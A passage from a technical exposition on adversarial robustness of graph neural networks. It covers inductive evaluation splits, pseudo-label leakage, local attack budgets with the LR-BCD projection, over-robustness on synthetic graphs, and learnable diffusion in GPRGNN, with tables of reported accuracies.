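| Xu and colleagues, 2019 | Edges | Pseudo-labels |
| Xu and colleagues, 2020 | Edges | Pseudo-labels |
| Chen and colleagues, 2021 | Edges | None from distillation in the similar 2019 method |
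| Li and colleagues, 2022 | Edges and features | Not covered by the classification |
| Guo and colleagues, 2022 | Edges | Not covered by the classification |

Gosch and colleagues say that earlier work "usually" used self-training, but they name only the two papers by Xu and colleagues. The evidence that pseudo-labels leaked test information is therefore firm for those two papers and weaker for the rest. The memorization argument applies to all eight evasion experiments, whether or not they used self-training, because the defender had the clean graph in each.

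Memorized pairs of features and labels are also less useful against attacks that change features, because the network may no longer produce the memorized label once the attacker edits a paper's words. The leak is therefore a greater concern for the results on edge attacks than for those of Deng and Feng, whose attackers change only features.

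## Inductive splits: what they remove and what they leave

Pseudo-labels leak test information only if the first network can classify the test nodes using their clean edges. Gosch and colleagues prevented this leak by removing the test nodes from the training graph. They kept self-training and adversarial training, so any robustness they measured had to generalize to nodes absent from both networks' training.

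### A training graph without the test papers

On the small citation networks, the training set had 20 labeled papers per class and the validation set had another 20 per class. The test set was a stratified 10% of all papers, so each class had the same share of it as of the whole graph. The remaining papers stayed in the training graph without labels and could receive pseudo-labels. The experiments used only the largest connected component of each graph, which on Cora has 2,485 of the 2,708 papers. Cora therefore had 140 labeled training papers, 140 validation papers, about 249 test papers and about 1,956 unlabeled ones.

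Removing a paper from the graph also removes its edges. Cora's training graph keeps 84% of the papers and, if the held-out papers were chosen at random, about 0.84², or 71%, of the citations. The developer adds the validation papers to choose the best version of the network, then the test papers for the final attack.

The inductive test set on Cora has 249 papers, compared with 2,205 in the transductive experiment, so its results are noisier. At an accuracy near 45%, the standard error on one split is about 3 percentage points.

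### Why the memorizing wrapper no longer wins

The quantity to minimize is now

$$\mathbb E_{(G',y')\sim\mathcal D(G,y)}\Big[\max_{\tilde G'\in\Phi(G')}\ \sum_{i\in I}\mathbf 1\{f_\theta(\tilde G')_i\neq y'_i\}\Big],$$

which is the earlier inductive objective with an attacker added: $\tilde G'$ is the version of the later graph $G'$ that the attacker produces, and $I$ is still the set of new nodes. The developer has to fix $\theta$ before anyone knows $G'$. The attacker moves after the draw and can tailor the edge changes to the new nodes.

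The wrapper that gave perfect robustness in the transductive setting would return $f_\theta(G)$, but $G$ has no entry for a new node. To protect the new nodes, it would have to recover $G'$ from $\tilde G'$, and that can be impossible even in principle. Suppose a new paper $v$ could arrive in two equally likely ways, with the same words in both:

- $v$ belongs to topic 1 and cites papers $a$ and $b$, both on topic 1.
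- $v$ belongs to topic 2 and cites papers $c$ and $d$, both on topic 2.

A network that relies on the citations classifies $v$ correctly in both cases. Now suppose an attacker can flip two edges. In the first case, the attacker deletes the link to $b$ and adds one to $c$; in the second, the attacker deletes the link to $d$ and adds one to $a$. Either way, $v$ now cites $a$ and $c$. The two attacked graphs are identical, so any classifier makes the same prediction for both and is wrong in at least one. Its expected error on $v$ is at least 1/2 under attack, compared with zero on the clean graph.

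Memorizing the training graph cannot change this. Gosch and colleagues make the general point that, because the loss is an expectation over later graphs, information from the training graph cannot produce a perfectly robust model that keeps its clean accuracy. The example also shows that adversarial training has its own limit here, because some attacks destroy the evidence a classifier needs.

Nobody can compute the expectation for a real citation network, so the experiments estimate it by averaging over three random splits, each with one held-out test set.

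### What attacks during training add to self-training

Without test papers in the training graph, pseudo-labels can help only by giving the network more examples to learn from, but they still helped. Under a PR-BCD attack at ε = 25%, an ordinary GCN on Citeseer had an accuracy of 38.0%. Self-training alone raised it by 7.5 points and self-training combined with adversarial training raised it by 5.8 points, so adding adversarial training made the result slightly worse.

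The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of GCN and APPNP under the same test attack. APPNP first classifies each node from its own features, then spreads the results through the graph in ten steps with weights fixed in advance. The adversarial versions were trained against PR-BCD at ε = 20%. The last column is the difference between the previous two.

| Network and dataset | Ordinary training | Self-training | Self-training plus adversarial training | Added by the attacks |
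|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Citeseer | 38.0 | 45.5 | 43.8 | −1.7 |
| GCN, Cora | 44.1 | 48.7 | 49.1 | +0.4 |
| GCN, Cora-ML | 38.0 | 44.3 | 44.7 | +0.4 |
| GCN, Pubmed | 39.3 | 42.2 | 44.6 | +2.4 |
| APPNP, Citeseer | 40.2 | 43.9 | 44.5 | +0.6 |
| APPNP, Cora | 47.2 | 51.2 | 51.4 | +0.2 |
| APPNP, Cora-ML | 42.3 | 45.7 | 46.6 | +0.9 |
| APPNP, Pubmed | 40.4 | 45.3 | 48.4 | +3.1 |

Self-training added between 2.9 and 7.5 points. For these two networks, adversarial training added about one point on average on top of that. The ranking from the transductive experiments therefore still holds without the leak.

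Most of the differences in the last column are too small to interpret. Citeseer's test set has 211 papers, so a 1.7-point difference amounts to fewer than four papers per split, and a 0.4-point difference on Cora amounts to about one paper. Pubmed has almost 2,000 test papers, so its gains of 2.4 and 3.1 points are the most credible in the table.

Three splits are also too few to show reliably how much the results would vary with other splits. The standard error of the 5.8-point gain on Citeseer is 2.4 points. With only three values, a 95% confidence interval extends about 4.3 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from −4.5 to +16 points. For the 7.5-point gain from self-training alone, the interval runs from about 0.6 to 14.4. The stronger argument for self-training is that it helped both networks on all four datasets.

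Adversarial training helped more consistently, though still modestly, when the attacker also had a limit at each node. With LR-BCD in both training and testing, at the same budgets as before, adversarial training added 1.0 to 3.6 points to self-training for GCN and 1.3 to 3.9 points for APPNP, depending on the dataset.

Gosch and colleagues found that attacks without pseudo-labels could reduce robustness in the transductive setting. On the small graphs, they always combined inductive adversarial training with self-training, so these experiments do not show whether the same happens with unseen test nodes.

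OGB arXiv gives a partial answer, because every paper in its training set has a true label, so self-training adds nothing. The dataset is also split by date, so the test papers are later than the training papers. The table shows APPNP's accuracy on this dataset after training with a budget of 5%.

| APPNP on OGB arXiv | No attack | LR-BCD, ε = 10% | PR-BCD, ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.6 | 48.4 | 46.9 |
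| Trained against LR-BCD | 68.2 | 54.0 | 50.4 |
| Trained against PR-BCD | 68.2 | 52.6 | 44.7 |

So adversarial training can help without pseudo-labels, by up to 5.6 points here, though it lost 2.4 points on the clean graph. But the network trained against PR-BCD did worse than the ordinary one when attacked with PR-BCD. The test budget was twice the training budget, which may be part of the reason.

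### GAT gains much more

GCN and APPNP both average over neighbors with weights that training cannot adjust. A graph attention network (GAT) learns to compute each neighbor's weight from the features of the two linked nodes, so it could learn to give less weight to a suspicious link. The next table shows the results of repeating the PR-BCD experiment at ε = 25% with GAT.

| GAT | Ordinary training | Self-training | Self-training plus adversarial training | Added by the attacks |
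|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 35.7 | 48.0 | 59.8 | +11.8 |
| Cora | 43.5 | 41.7 | 58.6 | +16.9 |
| Cora-ML | 33.1 | 36.0 | 51.0 | +15.0 |
| Pubmed | 38.4 | 37.6 | 48.3 | +10.7 |

On Citeseer, the ordinary GCN scored 38.0%, while GAT scored 10.0 points higher with self-training and 21.8 points higher with adversarial training added. On Cora and Pubmed, self-training alone did not help GAT, and the whole gain came from adversarial training.

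In their discussion of related work, Gosch and colleagues write that adversarial training makes GAT more robust, but not more robust than a GCN. This is hard to reconcile with the PR-BCD results in the same paper, where at ε = 25% adversarially trained GAT beats adversarially trained GCN on all four datasets, by 16 points on Citeseer.

The remark fits the LR-BCD results better. When both networks trained and faced their final test with that attack, at ε = 25%, GAT was behind on three of the four datasets:

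| Accuracy under LR-BCD after training against it | Citeseer | Cora | Cora-ML | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 56.2 | 58.3 | 59.4 | 60.7 |
| GAT | 53.7 | 54.4 | 59.2 | 61.2 |

The certificates on Citeseer support the same conclusion. After training against PR-BCD, the smoothed GCN's predictions were correct and certified against three added edges for 11.8% of nodes, compared with 2.9% for the smoothed GAT.

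PR-BCD also appears to have been too weak against GAT. LR-BCD has the same global budget plus a limit at each node, so any graph it finds is also allowed under PR-BCD, which has only the global budget. PR-BCD should therefore do at least as much damage. But on Citeseer, the GAT trained against PR-BCD kept 59.8% accuracy under PR-BCD and only 55.6% under LR-BCD. On Cora, the figures were 58.6% and 53.8%. The Citeseer network's worst-case accuracy under the global budget is thus at most 55.6%, and the 59.8% overstates its robustness.

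A fairer comparison takes the lower of the two figures for each network. By that measure, adversarial training still improved the self-trained GAT by 11 to 20 points, and the resulting network scored 4 to 12 points higher than the corresponding GCN. The weaker attack therefore explains only part of the large gain, although a search method such as EvA might reduce the gain further.

Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, found a similar pattern in networks where each node can attend to every other node. Several components of these networks, such as shortest-path distances, change abruptly when an edge is added, so standard gradient attacks can't handle them. Foth and colleagues built smooth substitutes that agree with the original network on every unweighted graph. Their attacks showed that some graph transformers were even more fragile than ordinary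 GNNs, but adversarial training with the same attacks made them substantially more robust. Foth and colleagues concluded that flexible architectures can learn robustness much better than classic GNNs. One of their tests was inductive node classification on CLUSTER, a collection of separate synthetic graphs, so no training graph contains test edges.

### What a defender can still remember

In a citation network that grows, the old papers and their edges remain. A defender could keep a copy of them and repair part of the attacked graph. With old nodes listed before new ones, the repair is

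$$\begin{pmatrix}\tilde A_{\text{old,old}}&\tilde A_{\text{old,new}}\\ \tilde A_{\text{new,old}}&\tilde A_{\text{new,new}}\end{pmatrix}\ \longrightarrow\ \begin{pmatrix}A&\tilde A_{\text{old,new}}\\ \tilde A_{\text{new,old}}&\tilde A_{\text{new,new}}\end{pmatrix},$$

where $A$ is the stored training graph. That the other three blocks are out of reach is an inference, but a simple one: the defender has never seen their clean entries.

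The repair does block some indirect attacks. A two-layer GCN also uses the neighbors' neighbors, so an attacker can harm the prediction for a new paper $v$ by linking the old paper $v$ cites to old papers on another topic. The stored copy would remove those links, but not a false link from $v$ itself to any of these papers.

An attacker who expects the repair will therefore use only node pairs that include a new node, and this restriction seems to weaken the attack little. In an ablation on Cora-ML, Akhondzadeh and colleagues compared a search that changed arbitrary pairs with one whose random changes always included an attacked node that was still classified correctly. At ε = 10%, the unrestricted search lowered accuracy to 48.3%, while the restricted one lowered it to 42.0% because it had fewer useless pairs to try. A wrapper that restores old edges would probably give a network little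 extra robustness on new nodes, although none of these papers tests one.

Memorized pseudo-labels should not help much either. If the network has memorized the topic of every old paper and the attacker links $v$ to an old paper on topic 2, the network's confident and correct prediction for that paper pulls $v$ more strongly towards topic 2.

The formulation by Gosch and colleagues also covers two kinds of change other than growth. In an evolving graph, the old nodes also gain and lose edges, and the evaluation can include these nodes as well as the new ones. In the other case, the later graph is a separate draw with no connection to the training graph, and the expectation is over $(G',y')\sim\mathcal D$. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) gives molecules, scene graphs of images and new wireless deployments as examples of wholly new graphs.

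| Later graph | What a stored copy of the training graph can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Growing: new nodes join, old edges stay | Restore edges between old nodes | New papers in a citation index |
| Evolving: old nodes change too | Restore old edges, but also undo genuine changes | Members of a social network |
| Wholly new | Nothing | A new molecule |

On evolving graphs, overall robust accuracy can hide a failure on new nodes. Suppose the test covers 900 old nodes and 100 new ones, and after the attack the network gets 80% of the old nodes right from memory but only 45% of the new ones. The overall robust accuracy would be 76.5%. Reporting accuracy separately for old and new nodes would reveal the difference.

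The experiments on the small citation networks all simulate growth somewhat artificially. They treat a random 10% of papers as new, but these include old papers that training papers already cite. A real new paper has references but no citations, and its topic may have barely existed when the training data ended. The split by date in OGB arXiv is closer to this situation.

### Have robustness papers changed their tests?

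Liu, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks via Graph Subspace Energy Optimization*, cite the memorization argument and study adversarial training in what they call a fully inductive setting. Their training attack maximizes the network's loss plus the sum of a chosen range of the adjacency matrix's singular values, because they observed that this sum rises as attacks get stronger. They report better robust accuracy than earlier adversarial training methods on seven datasets, and better clean accuracy too.

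Liu and colleagues use the word "inductive" more strictly than Gosch and colleagues. They describe unlabeled data as unavailable during training, whereas Gosch and colleagues keep most unlabeled nodes in the training graph. The difference is large when labels are scarce. If Cora's training graph contained only 140 randomly chosen nodes, it would have only about 15 edges, hardly enough to learn from citations or to train against edge attacks. A strict split therefore needs many more labels, and it rules out self-training. Results from the two kinds of split are not directly comparable, even when both papers call their setting inductive.

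Akhondzadeh and colleagues use a third variant for EvA. They put 10% of the nodes in each of the training, validation and test sets, leave 60% unlabeled, and average over five splits. They also sample nodes without balancing the classes, which they consider more realistic than choosing the same number of labeled nodes per class. On Cora-ML, their split gives about 280 labels instead of 140.

Work on certificates has moved in the same direction. *AuditVotes* (2025) excludes validation and test nodes from its training graph, citing the transductive pitfall. The change is harder for conformal prediction. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* explains that in an inductive attack, the altered test nodes also influence the predictions for calibration nodes through the edges between them, so the defender can no longer rely on clean calibration scores. The paper therefore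 keeps the transductive setup.

The largest recent comparison still uses a transductive setting. For their 2026 benchmark, Ngo and colleagues ran more than 453,000 experiments with 10% of the nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. Half of the tests are poisoning tests, which retrain the network on the altered graph and so avoid the flaw. In the other half, the defender trains on the clean edges of the test nodes. This matters little for an ordinary GCN that learns only from true labels, but it could give an unfair advantage to a defense that uses pseudo-labels or stored edges.

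More papers are also reporting self-training as a separate baseline. *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) compares ordinary, self-trained and adversarially trained networks under adaptive attacks on Cora, so readers can separate the effect of the pseudo-labels from that of training against attacks.

The transductive setup is still common outside robustness research. *Global Communication or Graph-Specific Memory?* (2026) observes that common node-classification benchmarks train and evaluate a model on the same graph and features, which it calls "exact replay". The paper studies graph transformers that pass information between distant nodes through a small shared memory. On a fixed graph, this memory can be frozen after training, and a sufficiently wide network that processes each node separately can then reproduce the transformer's predictions. A high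 score on such a benchmark therefore does not prove that the transformer needed to pass information across the graph.

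## Limiting changes at each node

Even when the test nodes are absent from training, a test can be unrealistic because it may let the attacker change too many edges at one node. A global budget limits only the total number of edge changes, so the attacker could use ten of them on a paper with two neighbors, deleting both links and adding eight to papers on another topic. All of that paper's edges would then be false, and no classifier could be expected to infer its topic from them.

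Gosch and colleagues illustrate the problem with Cora-ML. They write that a 5% budget allows 798 changes, although the average node has 5.68 neighbors and most have fewer than three. As noted earlier, the figure of 798 comes from counting every undirected edge twice, and the actual budget is 399 changes.

After the correction, the budget is 70 times the average number of neighbors instead of 140. This is below the "100 times or more" that Gosch and colleagues describe as common, but still enough to rewire many neighborhoods completely.

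### Where the attacker spends the budget

The budgets in their inductive tests are much smaller, because ε refers only to edges at the attacked nodes. Cora-ML has about 281 test papers, so ε = 25% allows about 199 changes, or 0.7 per test paper. But attacks don't spread their changes evenly. In the optimal strategy that Geisler and colleagues derived, the attacker starts with the nodes nearest the decision boundary and changes edges at each node until the network misclassifies that node, then moves on to the next. The strategy doesn't depend on how many neighbors a node originally had.

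Gosch and colleagues attacked a self-trained GCN on Cora-ML with PR-BCD at ε = 10% and ε = 25%. For each node where the attack succeeded, they compared the number of adversarial edges with the number of original neighbors. They report that a majority had more changes than neighbors, although their chart caption reads only "a notable amount", and they give no percentage in either place. Such attacks can still be small, since two changes are enough for a node with one neighbor.

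Researchers who attack one node at a time usually limit the number of edge changes to about the node's number of neighbors or fewer. Foth and colleagues call a budget small to moderate if it is at most half the number of neighbors, and large if it is between half and all of it. A small percentage of a whole graph's edges can still be an extreme budget for one node. In their single-node attacks on the synthetic CLUSTER graphs, 0.2% or 0.5% of a graph's edges was on average a small to moderate budget, but 2% let the attacker change more edges than the node had neighbors.

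### When the edges point to another class

An attack is supposed to change the model's prediction without changing the correct answer. Nobody can check this by looking at a graph, so *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch et al.) uses synthetic data for which the best possible classifier is known exactly.

These are the random two-class graphs introduced earlier, with 1,000 nodes and the same link probabilities. An average node has about 3.15 neighbors from its own class and 0.75 from the other. Each node also has 21 numerical features drawn from a bell curve around its class average. $K$ is the distance between the two class averages in standard deviations. When $K$ is small, the features barely distinguish the classes and the edges matter a lot. At $K=5$, the features are almost enough on their own.

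For each value of $K$, they generated ten training graphs and added a new node to each graph 1,000 times. They then linked each new node to nodes from the other class and checked whether the best classifier's prediction changed. This classifier picks the most likely class given the features, the edges and the labels of the existing nodes. The table shows, in percent, its accuracy before the attack and the share of nodes for which its prediction changed.

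| | $K=0.5$ | $K=1$ | $K=1.5$ | $K=2$ | $K=3$ | $K=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy from features alone | 59.0 | 68.4 | 76.5 | 83.4 | 92.6 | 99.3 |
| Best accuracy from features and edges | 90.3 | 91.7 | 93.1 | 94.7 | 97.4 | 99.8 |
| Answer changed by 1 added edge | 11.2 | 9.1 | 6.8 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| By 2 added edges | 31.2 | 25.7 | 19.8 | 14.1 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| By 4 added edges | 73.0 | 66.6 | 58.1 | 47.0 | 25.7 | 3.4 |
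| By as many as the node has neighbors | 60.0 | 55.4 | 49.1 | 39.6 | 21.9 | 3.2 |
| By two more than that | 100 | 99.4 | 92.9 | 80.5 | 51.7 | 9.1 |

The jump between the last two rows occurs because each false link divides the odds of the original class by about 4.2. If all of a node's neighbors share its class, an equal number of false links cancels their evidence exactly, and the classification depends only on the features. With two more false links, the links alone give odds of about 18 to 1 against the original class, and at $K=1$ the features are rarely strong enough to outweigh that.

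The percentages are lower bounds on how often a budget permits such a change, because they come from one way of using the whole budget. They also depend on the model that generated the graphs. Gosch and colleagues chose that model's link probabilities to fit Cora, but Cora has seven classes and word features, and nobody knows the best possible classifier for it.

"Changing the true class" here means changing which class the available evidence best supports, not what the paper is about. A perfect reader who mistook the altered graph for a genuine one would now give a different answer.

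### Why such graphs make bad training examples

Adversarial training keeps the original label however much the attack changes the edges. Suppose a training paper is on topic 1, its words favor neither of two topics, and its only two neighbors are both on topic 1. Under the link probabilities of the synthetic graphs, its words and links give odds of about 18 to 1 for topic 1. The attack then deletes both links and adds two links to papers on topic 2. Each of these four changes divides the odds for topic 1 by 4.2, so the odds become about 18 to 1 for topic 2.

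The training label is still topic 1. About 95% of genuine papers with those words and edges would be on topic 2, so the weight update trains the network to give an answer that is wrong for nearly all of them. The network can fit the label by memorizing the paper's words or by relying less on edges in general. If it relies less on edges, it loses some of the information that makes a GNN useful.

Gosch and colleagues call a network over-robust if it keeps its prediction after the best classifier has changed its own. They count how many changes each prediction survives, relative to the node's number of neighbors, and calculate what share of that robustness lies beyond the point where the correct answer changes. For an ordinarily trained GCN at $K=0.5$, with as many changes allowed as the node has neighbors, the share was 30.3% under a weak attack that added links to nodes with similar features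 and 11.4% under Nettack, a stronger attack. The standard measure of robust accuracy counts over-robustness in a network's favor, most of all for a network that ignores edges altogether.

They found a similar pattern in inductive tests on Cora-ML. Under a version of the weak attack, the median prediction for papers with a single neighbor withstood more than ten changes. They suspect that the most stable quarter of predictions is over-robust, but they could not confirm this because the best possible classifier is not known.

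Existing comparisons still have some value despite over-robustness. In the synthetic experiments, the ranking of the networks under strong attacks was consistent whether or not the measure excluded class-changing graphs, but under weak attacks it could change significantly. Gosch and colleagues reduced over-robustness without lowering accuracy by adding label propagation, which spreads the known training labels along the edges. For the GCN at $K=0.5$, this lowered the share from 30.3% to 20.9%.

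They also prove that robustness need not reduce accuracy on a newly added node if only changes that preserve the correct class count as attacks. The best classifier then has neither adversarial errors nor over-robust predictions. This is nearly true by definition, since the same classifier determines which changes count as attacks. But the result does identify one source of the usual trade-off between robustness and accuracy. If the budget includes graphs that change the node's correct class, a network cannot both predict the attacked node's original label and correctly classify genuine nodes that look the same.

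Training on such graphs may still be justified. If attackers can rewire whole neighborhoods, many suspicious neighborhoods at test time will be fake, and it may be best to ignore their edges. The original labels are bad targets only if most nodes with those edges are genuine.

### How LR-BCD enforces both limits

Single-node attacks and certificates already used local budgets, but according to Gosch and colleagues, no attack on many nodes at once did. In their 2022 work on spectral adversarial training, Li and colleagues instead ran a single-node attack on each node in turn, which takes a lot of computation. LR-BCD optimizes all the changes together. It keeps PR-BCD's gradient steps and random blocks of node pairs but replaces the projection.

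PR-BCD's projection subtracts a single number $\mu$ from every score, and bisection finds it quickly. With local budgets, the nearest permitted point would require a separate number for each node as well:

$$P_{uv}=\operatorname{clip}(S_{uv}-\mu-\lambda_u-\lambda_v,\,0,\,1).$$

Here $S_{uv}$ is the score of the pair after the gradient step, and $P_{uv}$ is its value after the projection. Every pair connects the numbers of two nodes, so the attacker would have to solve for thousands of these numbers jointly.

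Gosch and colleagues avoid this by treating the projection as a knapsack problem. Each candidate change has a value, its score, and uses up three capacities: the global budget and the local budgets of its two nodes. They fill the knapsack greedily:

1. Sort the candidate changes by score, from highest to lowest.
2. Take the next one and check the global budget and both local budgets.
3. If all three have enough left, accept the change and subtract it from each. Otherwise, skip it.
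4. Stop when the global budget runs out or no positive scores remain.

Suppose the global budget is 2, every node has a local budget of 1, and there are four candidates:

| Candidate | Score | Global budget left | Local budgets left | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $uv$ | 0.9 | 2 | $u$: 1, $v$: 1 | Accept |
| $uw$ | 0.8 | 1 | $u$: 0, $w$: 1 | Skip |
| $ux$ | 0.6 | 1 | $u$: 0, $x$: 1 | Skip |
| $wx$ | 0.5 | 1 | $w$: 1, $x$: 1 | Accept |

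LR-BCD flips $uv$ and $wx$. With only the global budget, the attacker would flip $uv$ and $uw$, which have the two highest scores and both involve node $u$.

The table shows the final step, in which every accepted change uses one whole unit. During the attack, a change uses only its score, clipped to between 0 and 1. Accepting $uv$ then leaves $u$ with 0.1, too little for $uw$ or $ux$, so the same two pairs are kept. This follows the pseudocode, which skips a pair that does not fit; in the paper's main text, such a pair uses what remains. PR-BCD would subtract 0.2 from all four scores and keep every pair, with values of 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3.

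LR-BCD tends to keep fewer candidates only once their scores are large enough for the local budgets to matter. For example, a node with a local budget of 1 can hold ten changes with scores of 0.1 each. The attack inside the training loop has only 20 steps to build up larger scores, so Gosch and colleagues multiply its learning rate by 20.

Sorting a block of $b$ pairs takes $O(b\log b)$ time, and going through the sorted list takes less. For $b=500{,}000$, the block size in the tests on the smaller graphs, sorting takes on the order of ten million comparisons. Memory grows in proportion to $b$, as with PR-BCD, as long as $b$ is at least the number of nodes. On OGB arXiv, where the test attack used a block of three million pairs, adversarial training with LR-BCD needed less than 20 GB of memory and about ten seconds per round.

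### Does the greedy rule miss better attacks?

The greedy rule can miss the set of changes with the highest total score. For example, four nodes in a chain might have scores of 0.8 for $ab$, 0.9 for $bc$ and 0.8 for $cd$, with a global budget of 2 and local budgets of 1. The greedy rule accepts $bc$, which blocks both other pairs, and ends with a total score of 0.9. Choosing $ab$ and $cd$ would have given 1.6.

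To check the new projection, Gosch and colleagues removed the local limits and compared LR-BCD with PR-BCD on self-trained networks on Cora-ML. They found that the two attacks did similar damage and took this as a sign that the greedy approach is suitable. But without local limits, picking the highest-scoring whole flips always maximizes the total score, and the chain problem cannot arise. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much more damage an attack could do than the greedy one when local limits apply, so accuracy under LR-BCD may overstate a network's worst-case accuracy.

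The limits weakened the attack, as expected. The table shows the percentage accuracy of an ordinary GCN in the inductive tests. The local budget was half of each node's neighbors.

| Dataset | No attack | LR-BCD, ε = 5% | PR-BCD, ε = 5% | LR-BCD, ε = 10% | PR-BCD, ε = 10% | LR-BCD, ε = 25% | PR-BCD, ε = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 72.0 | 62.5 | 59.3 | 54.7 | 51.7 | 45.3 | 38.0 |
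| Cora | 79.9 | 67.5 | 66.7 | 60.8 | 59.1 | 47.9 | 44.1 |
| Cora-ML | 82.5 | 66.0 | 66.2 | 59.2 | 57.4 | 48.5 | 38.0 |
| Pubmed | 77.4 | 64.3 | 62.2 | 60.4 | 54.0 | 52.8 | 39.3 |

At ε = 5%, local limits raised accuracy by at most about three points, probably because the attacker can use a small budget on nodes that need only one change. At ε = 25%, they raised it by 4 to 14 points, but the GCN's accuracy was still 25 to 34 points lower than without an attack. Unrealistic rewiring explains part of the fragility that earlier tests found, but most of it remains when changes at each node are limited to half its number of neighbors.

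### How large should the local budget be?

Gosch and colleagues cap the changes at each node at half its number of neighbors, rounded down, and at a quarter on OGB arXiv. They say they found half reasonable for every other dataset.

The synthetic model gives this choice some support. If a node has $a$ neighbors from its own class and $b$ from the other, and its features favor neither, the edges still favor its own class after $k$ changes as long as $a-b-k>0$. With $k=(a+b)/2$, that requires $a>3b$, so more than three quarters of the neighbors must share the node's class. In the synthetic graphs fitted to Cora, the average share is about 81%. A budget of half the node's neighbors is therefore close to the limit for an average node and too large for many others. A local budget reduces the number of perturbed graphs in which the node's correct class changes, but does not eliminate them. At $K=1$,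 even one added edge changed the correct class for 9.1% of nodes.

Rounding down makes the limit strict for small neighborhoods. A paper with one neighbor has a budget of zero, so the attacker cannot remove its only link or add a new one. A paper with two or three neighbors has a budget of one change. On OGB arXiv, papers with up to three neighbors have a budget of zero. In reality, these poorly connected papers are the easiest for an attacker to get misclassified, so LR-BCD may make a network look safer for them than it is.

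Other researchers have tried to limit attacks through properties of the whole graph, such as the distribution of neighbor counts. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* gives a counterexample in which an attacker takes a link between two papers on topic 1 and another between two papers on topic 2, and swaps their endpoints so that both links join papers on different topics. All four papers keep the same number of neighbors. Repeating the swap can turn a graph in which most neighbors share a topic into one in which most don't. A local budget would at least limit this, because each swap uses two changes at each of the four papers.

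*AHSG* (2024) also argues that neither a budget nor constraints on graph properties preserve a graph's meaning. Its attack instead limits changes in the latent representations, the internal vectors that a network computes for the nodes. This limit adapts to each node, but it assumes that the vectors capture the correct class. In an over-robust network, the vectors could change little even after the evidence favors another class.

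Gosch and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear strategy for finding the best local budget. If the process that generated the data is known, researchers can use it to work out how many changes preserve a node's class. In most applications it is unknown, so Gosch and colleagues leave the choice to experts in the field. For more evidence, they examined how much their trained networks still used the edges under each kind of budget.

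## Learnable graph diffusion under adversarial training

Gosch and colleagues used GPRGNN for this check. It has one trained coefficient for each number of hops, and these coefficients show directly how much the network relies on a paper's own words versus the papers around it. GPRGNN was also the most robust network in their inductive tests on small graphs.

### One formula for several networks

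GPRGNN starts with an MLP that turns each paper's words into a score for every topic. These scores form a matrix $H$ with one row per paper. The network then mixes the scores across the graph, a step known as graph diffusion:

$$Z=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\gamma_k N^kH,\qquad N=\tilde D^{-1/2}(A+I)\tilde D^{-1/2}.$$

$N$ is the normalized adjacency matrix of a GCN. Multiplying $H$ by $N$ once replaces each paper's scores with a weighted sum of its own scores and its neighbors' scores. Multiplying $k$ times brings in papers up to $k$ links away. The coefficient $\gamma_k$ is the weight on the result after $k$ multiplications, and a final softmax turns $Z$ into class probabilities.

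Several networks are special cases with coefficients that training cannot change:

| Network | Coefficients $\gamma_0,\gamma_1,\gamma_2,\dots$ | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | 1, 0, 0, … | Uses only the paper's own words |
| One GCN layer, without its nonlinear function | 0, 1, 0, … | One round of mixing |
| APPNP with ten rounds | 0.100, 0.090, 0.081, …, 0.349 | Spreads weight over all distances |
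| GPRGNN | Learned | Any of the above, or something else |

For APPNP, the coefficients are $\gamma_k=\alpha(1-\alpha)^k$ for $k<K$ and $\gamma_K=(1-\alpha)^K$. Gosch and colleagues set $\alpha=0.1$ and $K=10$, so $\gamma_{10}$, the weight on the last round, is about 0.35, and $\gamma_0$ is 0.1.

Their GPRGNN also has $K=10$, so it has eleven coefficients, which start at random values and train together with the MLP. Otherwise it closely matches their APPNP, with the same dropout rate, the same matrix $N$ and a two-layer MLP with 64 hidden units. The eleven coefficients add very little to the MLP's roughly 92,000 weights on Cora.

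ChebNetII, the other learnable network in the experiments, builds its sum from Chebyshev polynomials instead of plain powers. These follow the rule

$$T_0(M)=I,\qquad T_1(M)=M,\qquad T_k(M)=2M\,T_{k-1}(M)-T_{k-2}(M),$$

where $M$ is a normalized adjacency matrix without self-links, with its sign reversed. For example, $T_2(M)=2M^2-I$. Every weighted sum of these polynomials equals some weighted sum of powers, so ChebNetII can represent the same kinds of diffusion as GPRGNN, apart from the self-links. The purpose of the different form is numerical. It reduces the large swings that polynomials of high degree can develop between the points used to fit them.

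### How the balance affects an attack

In a one-hop example with plain averaging, a paper's final score is a weighted sum of its own score and its neighbors' average score. The paper belongs to the positive class and has two true neighbors, which each score +1. The attacker inserts neighbors that score −1. The table compares a network that relies mostly on neighbors with one that relies mostly on the paper itself.

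| Paper's own score | Inserted neighbors | Weights 0.2 (self) and 0.8 (neighbors) | Weights 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | None | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| +1 | One | +0.47 | +0.80 |
| +1 | Four | −0.07 | +0.60 |
| −1 | None | +0.60 | −0.40 |
| −1 | One | +0.07 | −0.60 |

With four inserted neighbors, the neighbors' average is $(2-4)/6=-1/3$. The first network outputs $0.2-0.8/3=-0.07$ and misclassifies the paper, while the second outputs $0.7-0.3/3=+0.6$. A network withstands this attack if it puts a weight above 1/4 on the paper itself.

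The last two rows show the drawback of the second network, which cannot use the paper's neighbors to correct the error if the paper's own words are misleading, whereas the first network can.

The best balance therefore depends on how many links the attacker may add. A local budget of half the paper's neighbors allows one insertion here, and the first network classifies the paper correctly in all four rows that have at most one insertion. Relying mostly on the paper itself is worthwhile only if the attacker can add more links than the paper originally had. GPRGNN can learn either balance during adversarial training, whereas the balance in a GCN or APPNP is fixed before training.

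### Results on unseen papers

On Citeseer, an LR-BCD attack at ε = 25% lowered the accuracy of a GPRGNN trained against LR-BCD from 73.7% to 70.1%. The same attack lowered an ordinary GCN's accuracy from 72.0% to 45.3%. These tests were inductive, so GPRGNN could not have memorized pseudo-labels for the test papers, as it did in the transductive experiment.

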